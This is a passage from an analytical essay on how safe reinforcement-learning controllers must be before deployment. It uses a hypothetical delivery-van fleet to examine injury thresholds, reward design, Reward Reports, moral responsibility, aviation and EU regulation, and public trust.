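A net reduction is the easiest threshold to defend in public, since a city that rejects the controller accepts 50 more injuries a year. The threshold ignores who is injured, however. A city could respond by giving each pedestrian injury a weight $w$ greater than 1, because pedestrians did not choose the risk and gain little from the vans. The controller then does more weighted harm than the present drivers if

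$$20+30w>80+20w,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w>6 .$$

Few people would count one pedestrian's injury as worse than six drivers' injuries. But if the city compares the controller with careful and competent drivers, the weight on a pedestrian's injury relative to a driver's has to exceed only about 1.6. The choice of comparison therefore affects the result more than a moderate disagreement about fairness does.

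Some people may reject the controller, regardless of the number of injuries, because they think nobody should make the streets more dangerous for one group without its agreement in order to protect another. This objection is weaker for most adults, who are sometimes pedestrians and sometimes in vehicles, because many of them gain overall. It remains just as strong for children and for people who cannot afford a car.

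An advantage of ALARP (keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable") is that it requires developers to make inexpensive safety improvements even when total risk is already low. It is harder to apply to a learned controller than to a machine guard or a fire door, because developers can always train the controller further, often at little cost. They therefore need a reason to stop, such as evidence that more training no longer reduces injuries or has begun to make the controller less safe in some conditions.

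An absolute limit is clearer, but it can leave the more dangerous option in place. The present drivers already exceed the limit of 1 in 1,000 for people in vehicles, and a stricter limit of 1 in 2,500 would also exclude the controller that cuts those people's risk by three quarters. It would be sensible to set a limit for each exposed group and apply ALARP below it. The city would still have to choose the limits, but it could no longer hide the pedestrians' injuries in a total for all groups.

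In a small trial of 50 vans for a year, the city should expect one pedestrian injury with human drivers and 1.5 with the controller, a difference too small to show reliably in accident counts. Developers would have to use simulation to look for the shift, then keep counting injuries by group as the fleet grows.

### An examination designed for people

Applying the competent-human threshold requires a way to measure competence. Accident rates are one measure, but they take years to collect. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) uses a professional examination instead. NATS, the British air traffic service, gives new trainees a five-month basic course that follows the regulator's requirements. The researchers rebuilt the course's exercises in a simulator so that software agents could attempt them.

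Agents can practise on about 30 exercises. The examination is three further 30-minute simulations that the developers do not see in advance. Instructors watch the agent and grade its safety, control of the aircraft, planning and coordination. A certified assessor then reads their reports and decides whether each skill is satisfactory, without using a fixed pass mark. An agent may fail for repeating a flaw in technique, but rarely for isolated small errors.

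One of the two agents tested follows rules drawn from interviews with experts, and the other searches for good flight paths by repeated trial. Neither was trained with RL, but the method would work equally well for a learned controller because it depends only on behaviour. A collision count would not penalise an agent that avoids every conflict at the last moment, but an instructor can fail it because trainees learn to leave aircraft on paths that will stay safely apart even if the controller gives no further instruction.

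Passing a simulator test for trainee air traffic controllers would show less about a machine than about a person. Examiners can assume that a trainee who handles three difficult exercises also understands speech and will notice if a pilot sounds confused. Carvell and colleagues do not assess their agents on communication or human factors. Ninety minutes of simulation also reveal little about rare failures. Human trainees must complete further training before they control real traffic, and a learned controller would also need further evidence.

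### Whose values enter through the reward

The fleet's developers may have moved risk onto pedestrians without meaning to. Suppose a van must either brake hard, with a 4% chance that somebody in a vehicle is injured, or swerve towards the pavement, with a 3% chance of injuring a pedestrian. If the reward deducts 10 points for any injury, braking loses 0.4 points on average and swerving 0.3, so training favours the swerve. If the penalty for injuring a pedestrian is 20 points, the average deduction for swerving rises to 0.6 and training favours braking. Choosing equal penalties, though seemingly neutral, is also a decision about who should bear the risk.

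Raji and Dobbe point out that a reward can benefit the organisation that deploys a system while harming other people. They criticise accounts of AI safety that assume a benevolent designer, because those who control a system can impose their priorities on people with less influence. A delivery firm, for example, pays for damaged vans and late parcels but may not pay for a pedestrian's fear of crossing the road. If its engineers build the reward from the firm's own costs, the policy will not learn to avoid causing that fear.

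Strawn and Sokol (2023), in *Certifiable Safety Techniques in Mobile Robots*, make a similar argument about robots among pedestrians. They want regulators to ask who defines safety and for whom, since public safety rules have often failed to protect everyone. They also list four models of risk regulation, based on quantitative analysis, democratic oversight, a regulator's enforcement powers, or a company's own risk management. The models can lead to conflicting decisions. An analyst might approve the vans because the total falls, while residents of the streets with the most crossings might vote to reject them.

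One reason to consult people at risk is practical. Residents may know that children run out from behind a particular bus stop, which would be as useful to the hazard analysis as to any debate about fairness. Raji and Dobbe also want affected communities to have meaningful ways to dissent. For the vans, that could mean giving residents the right to have a route suspended during an independent investigation of a complaint.

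The people who attend consultation meetings may not represent those who walk along the route, and residents can demand a level of safety that would keep human drivers, who are more dangerous, on the road. A firm can also hold a consultation after making all the important decisions. These problems are good reasons to consult before training begins and to publish the expected injuries for each group, but they don't justify leaving the decision to the developers, who have to choose the penalties anyway and usually bear none of the pedestrians' risk.

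Developers can then build the result into training by formulating the task as a constrained Markov decision process. If they count pedestrian injuries separately and set a limit on them, extra protection for people in vehicles cannot compensate for exceeding that limit.

### Reward Reports

Outsiders can challenge these choices only if they know about them. Interconnects' *Designing Societally Beneficial Reinforcement Learning Systems* summarises a proposal for Reward Reports, documents in which developers explain what a system optimises and what risks follow from that choice. Similar documents already exist for datasets and models. The proposal identifies four design choices that can cause harm, and the table illustrates them using the vans.

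| Design choice | Risk | Example |
|---|---|---|
| How far ahead the agent counts rewards | Costs fall outside the period counted | Training runs end at the delivery, so a van that then blocks the pavement loses nothing |
| What the reward contains | The agent exploits the wording | Equal penalties for all injuries favour swerving towards pedestrians |
| What information the agent receives | Simplifying the environment moves risk elsewhere | The simulator has no wheelchair users, who need longer to cross |
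| How many agents learn together | Their interaction changes customs | Vans from rival firms all learn that pedestrians step back if a van does not slow down |

The last example involves what the proposal calls exogenous feedback, in which a system changes the world beyond the domain its designers considered. When pedestrians learn to step back, the vans' accident record looks better, but the street has become less pleasant and perhaps no safer.

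Developers are supposed to keep a Reward Report up to date after deployment, so that it connects the original design with the harm people later observe. The report could therefore supply evidence for a safety case that the team revises during operation. It would also make some reviews much easier. For example, if a report on the simulated delivery vehicle gave the missing value of $\beta$, reviewers could see how many metres of progress are worth one collision.

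Even a reader who knows every penalty in the reward cannot predict what a policy will do, because its behaviour also depends on the simulator and the course of training. A useful report would therefore put the measured results for each group next to the reward. Companies may object that the reward is a trade secret, but they could show the full report to a regulator and publish only the results. The larger weakness of disclosure is that it does not give anyone the power to reject the system.

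### Who is responsible for an injury

Suppose one of the vans swerves away from a lorry and injures a pedestrian. No engineer chose that swerve or could have predicted it from the network's weights, and the remote supervisor had half a second to react. *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2018) examines such situations. People are usually morally responsible for a result only if they had enough control over it and enough knowledge of what they were doing. As machines make more decisions in conditions that nobody can fully specify, developers and operators may have too little of both, in which case nobody may be properly to blame for the harm.

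The FAA avoids the gap by assigning responsibility in advance. When automation takes over a pilot's task, responsibility moves from the pilot to the system's designer. The designer and maintainer are accountable for the AI unless the law assigns that duty to someone else, and the AI is never accountable. This is a good rule for aircraft because it requires one organisation to provide the evidence. But it does not fully answer Porter and colleagues, since the law can make a manufacturer pay for an injury without proof that anyone there acted wrongly.

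Developers control much more than the individual manoeuvre, because they choose the reward, the tests and the release date. If the van's developers saw 30 pedestrian injuries a year in their simulations instead of 20, they knew that somebody would probably be hurt, even if they could not say who or where. If they never counted pedestrians separately, they are responsible for failing to look. The responsibility gap is real only for harm that a careful team could not have anticipated, and a detailed safety case helps to show whether the harm was of that kind.

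Crash investigations support this reply. Investigators of the Uber crash blamed the company's safety culture. Raji and Dobbe also discuss a Tesla that crashed into a lorry near Williston, Florida, in May 2016, killing the Tesla's driver. The car did not distinguish the lorry's white side from the sky, and it neither braked nor gave a warning. Investigators listed overreliance on automation among the causes and found that the car's driver monitoring did not keep the driver engaged. They traced both accidents to decisions by people, although neither crash involved a controller that learned by itself on the road.

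The gap may grow if controllers continue to learn in service. Whittlestone, Arulkumaran and Crosby (2021), in *The Societal Implications of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a system that adjusts a building's energy use through so many small decisions that nobody could usefully review them, even afterwards. If the system also keeps changing its policy, its supervisors may not know which behaviour they are supervising. Developers can set limits that, when crossed, shut the system down and alert a person, but Whittlestone and colleagues question whether this is enough and suggest that some systems may have to wait until better oversight exists. A frozen controller avoids part of the problem because the organisation that approved a version can be held accountable for what it knew about that version.

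Regulators have not settled who is responsible for the decisions of systems that operate without a person. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that they ask applicants who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation, and adds that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. A supervisor with half a second to prevent a collision has no real control, and blaming that person would be unfair and would not improve safety.

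### What regulators accept

Civil aviation has the most detailed plans for approving learned components, but most of these plans do not yet cover RL. Aviation engineers grade functions from level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, down to level E, where it has no effect on safety. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA will at first accept learned components only at level C or lower, and only if developers trained them offline with supervised learning. A controller that flies the aircraft would usually fall outside those limits.

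EASA also does not lower the assurance level simply because the learned component is part of a larger system. This matters for designs with a backup controller or filter, which are attractive mainly because the learned part needs less trust. A team would have to agree with the regulator on how much credit to give an independent backup, and should not assume that the learned controller will be exempt from scrutiny.

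Europe has started with general guidance, while the United States has started with particular applications. EASA's proposed specifications of November 2025, which respond to the EU AI Act, do not yet cover RL. The draft concept paper of June 2026 covers it, but is only non-binding guidance for a future rule. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency is now moving towards requirements for specific domains.

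The draft concept paper also contains a version of the net-harm threshold. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog summary, an AI system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower. An EASA board would decide, and the reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failures. The idea is reasonable, because a regulator that counts only the harm from failures may keep out a system that prevents more accidents than it causes. But it would require less evidence for the systems whose benefits are easiest to overstate. If EASA adopts it, applicants should have to show the benefit separately for crew, passengers and people on the ground.

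The FAA approves applications case by case. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Its developers chose a level D function, whose failure would have only minor effects, so that they and the FAA could work out what evidence a neural network needs. They agreed on a method, and the network got no easier treatment for being a small part of the software. The experience is useful, but advising a pilot about altitude is very different from commanding the control surfaces ten times a second.

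The two regulators hope to share an industry standard, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) limits the first issue to supervised learning systems that do not adapt in service, up to level C. RL is to follow in the second issue. The first ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee has missed its target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026 and lists a separate analysis of what RL would require as due on 30 June 2027.

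Even the finished standard will not define how safe is safe enough. SAE International and EUROCAE treat safety in machine learning as performance at set thresholds with an accepted level of error, and the thresholds come from the safety assessment of the whole aircraft. Bezzecchi and colleagues report a different concern from the FAA, that the draft emphasises the development process over evaluation of the finished component. This concern is especially relevant to RL because two training runs that follow the same process can produce one safe policy and one dangerous one.

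For cars, the main specification is ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024. It extends the industry's existing safety standards to AI components in production vehicles and calls for an assurance argument, testing and monitoring in the field. It applies to AI generally, but much of its detail concerns datasets, so an RL team has to adapt it, much as AMLAS-RL adapted AMLAS. UL 4600, the US standard for autonomous vehicles, requires a safety case without prescribing a technology. It sets no numerical level of acceptable risk and does not address the ethics of releasing a product.

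The EU AI Act is broader, since its definition of AI includes systems that adapt after deployment and does not depend on how developers trained them. The European Commission lists data governance, transparency, documentation, human oversight and robustness among the duties for high-risk systems. Those duties were due to begin in August 2026 and August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as *The National Law Review* reported that month.

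Under the Act, providers of high-risk systems that keep learning must control feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. If a provider planned a change and had it assessed beforehand, the change does not require a new assessment. This may allow a system to keep learning in service legally, but the provider would have to describe the permitted changes well enough for someone to assess them. The requirements apply to aircraft and cars indirectly, through the rules for each industry.

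| Guidance or law | Status in early December 2026 | RL | Learning in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA guidance | Proposals and a draft concept paper | In the draft concept paper, but not yet in the proposed specifications | First approvals limited to offline training |
| FAA roadmap | Published in 2024, with approval case by case | No general method | Topic for research |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft | Left to the second issue | Excluded from the first issue |
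| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published | Covered only as part of AI in general | Monitoring and updates after release |
| EU AI Act | High-risk duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Covered | Covered, with conditions |

The Act also requires the remaining risk of a high-risk system to be "judged to be acceptable", but sets no numerical limit. The provider makes this judgement first, and for some products an independent body checks it. The FAA treats societal questions as outside its authority unless they affect safety. For example, it would examine a pilot-health monitor that works worse for some ethnic groups, because the monitor has to work for every pilot. No regulator in the table has a complete method for deciding whether a fleet like the vans should be allowed to shift risk from one group to another.

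Regulators have so far preferred frozen controllers. Whittlestone and colleagues expected most influential uses of RL to need some learning after deployment, because a frozen controller suits only static, strictly regulated environments. The satellite and drone experiments suggest that frozen policies can handle more variation than this prediction implies, so the regulators' preference is less limiting than it might seem.

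Approval depends on the regulator's independence as well as its rules. The FAA both regulates aviation and runs US air traffic control, so it sometimes has to judge its own technology. *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA's new AI-driven air traffic tool* (Johnsson, 2026) reported in October that the House transportation committee wanted the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review the FAA's assessment of the tool's risks. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reported that House Democrats sought details in November of safety testing, staff training and oversight for SMART, the agency's AI system. Outside review is slow and partly political, but it provides independent scrutiny that an agency cannot give itself.

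### What the public accepts

Official approval does not guarantee that people will use a system or tolerate it on their streets. *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (American Automobile Association, 2025) reported that 13% of US drivers would trust a self-driving vehicle enough to ride in one, up from 9% a year earlier, and about six in ten were afraid to. In medicine, *Patients' Trust in Health Systems to Use Artificial Intelligence* (Nong and Platt, 2025) found that, of about 2,000 US adults surveyed, 66% had little trust in their health system to use AI responsibly, and 58% had little trust in it to protect them from harm by an AI tool.

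People who trusted their health system in general were more likely to trust its use of AI, while knowledge of AI made no clear difference. A hospital that uses an RL system to advise on sepsis may therefore gain more trust from a good record of dealing with mistakes than from a leaflet about RL, though it would deserve that trust only if the system also worked.

Accidents can change attitudes quickly. In the American Automobile Association's surveys, the share of drivers afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018. Fatal crashes involving an Uber in Tempe and a Tesla had both occurred that March, so their effects on the surveys cannot be separated. *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability* (De Freitas, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found in experiments that people blame an automated car's maker even for accidents the car did not cause. Participants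 paid more attention to the automated car and more readily imagined how it could have avoided the crash. A fleet that halves injuries could still lose public support after one widely reported accident.

These studies rarely isolate RL. Respondents react to "self-driving vehicles" or "AI", which may combine supervised learning, hand-written rules and other methods, and most people have no reason to know how developers trained the software. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether the public would object to trial-and-error learning in particular. A survey could test this by describing the same vehicle and accident record to everyone and telling only half of them that the vehicle continues to learn on public roads.

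Surveys also measure different things under similar names. Acceptance is willingness to use a system or live alongside it. Trust is the belief that the system, or the organisation behind it, will behave as it should. Acceptability depends on whether there are good enough reasons to impose the risk, and it does not follow from acceptance or trust. For example, the driver in Florida accepted and relied on a system that could not recognise the danger ahead, and in the coffee-making experiment, explanations raised people's trust in agents that had just failed.

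Rejecting a system can be just as mistaken as accepting one, but it is sometimes right. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million over five years on a cancer adviser built on IBM's Watson. According to Raji and Dobbe, the programme ended without any doctor trusting the system enough to use it on patients. The doctors' caution was justified, because the system drew on guidelines and journal articles instead of patient records, and its advice was often too general to help. An education campaign that persuaded them to use it would have made their patients less safe.

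A survey might find that 70% of residents approve of the hypothetical vans because total injuries fall by half. This would be evidence of acceptance, mostly by people who also travel in vehicles, but it would not justify 30 pedestrian injuries a year when slower driving near crossings could prevent half of them for less than the city is already willing to pay.
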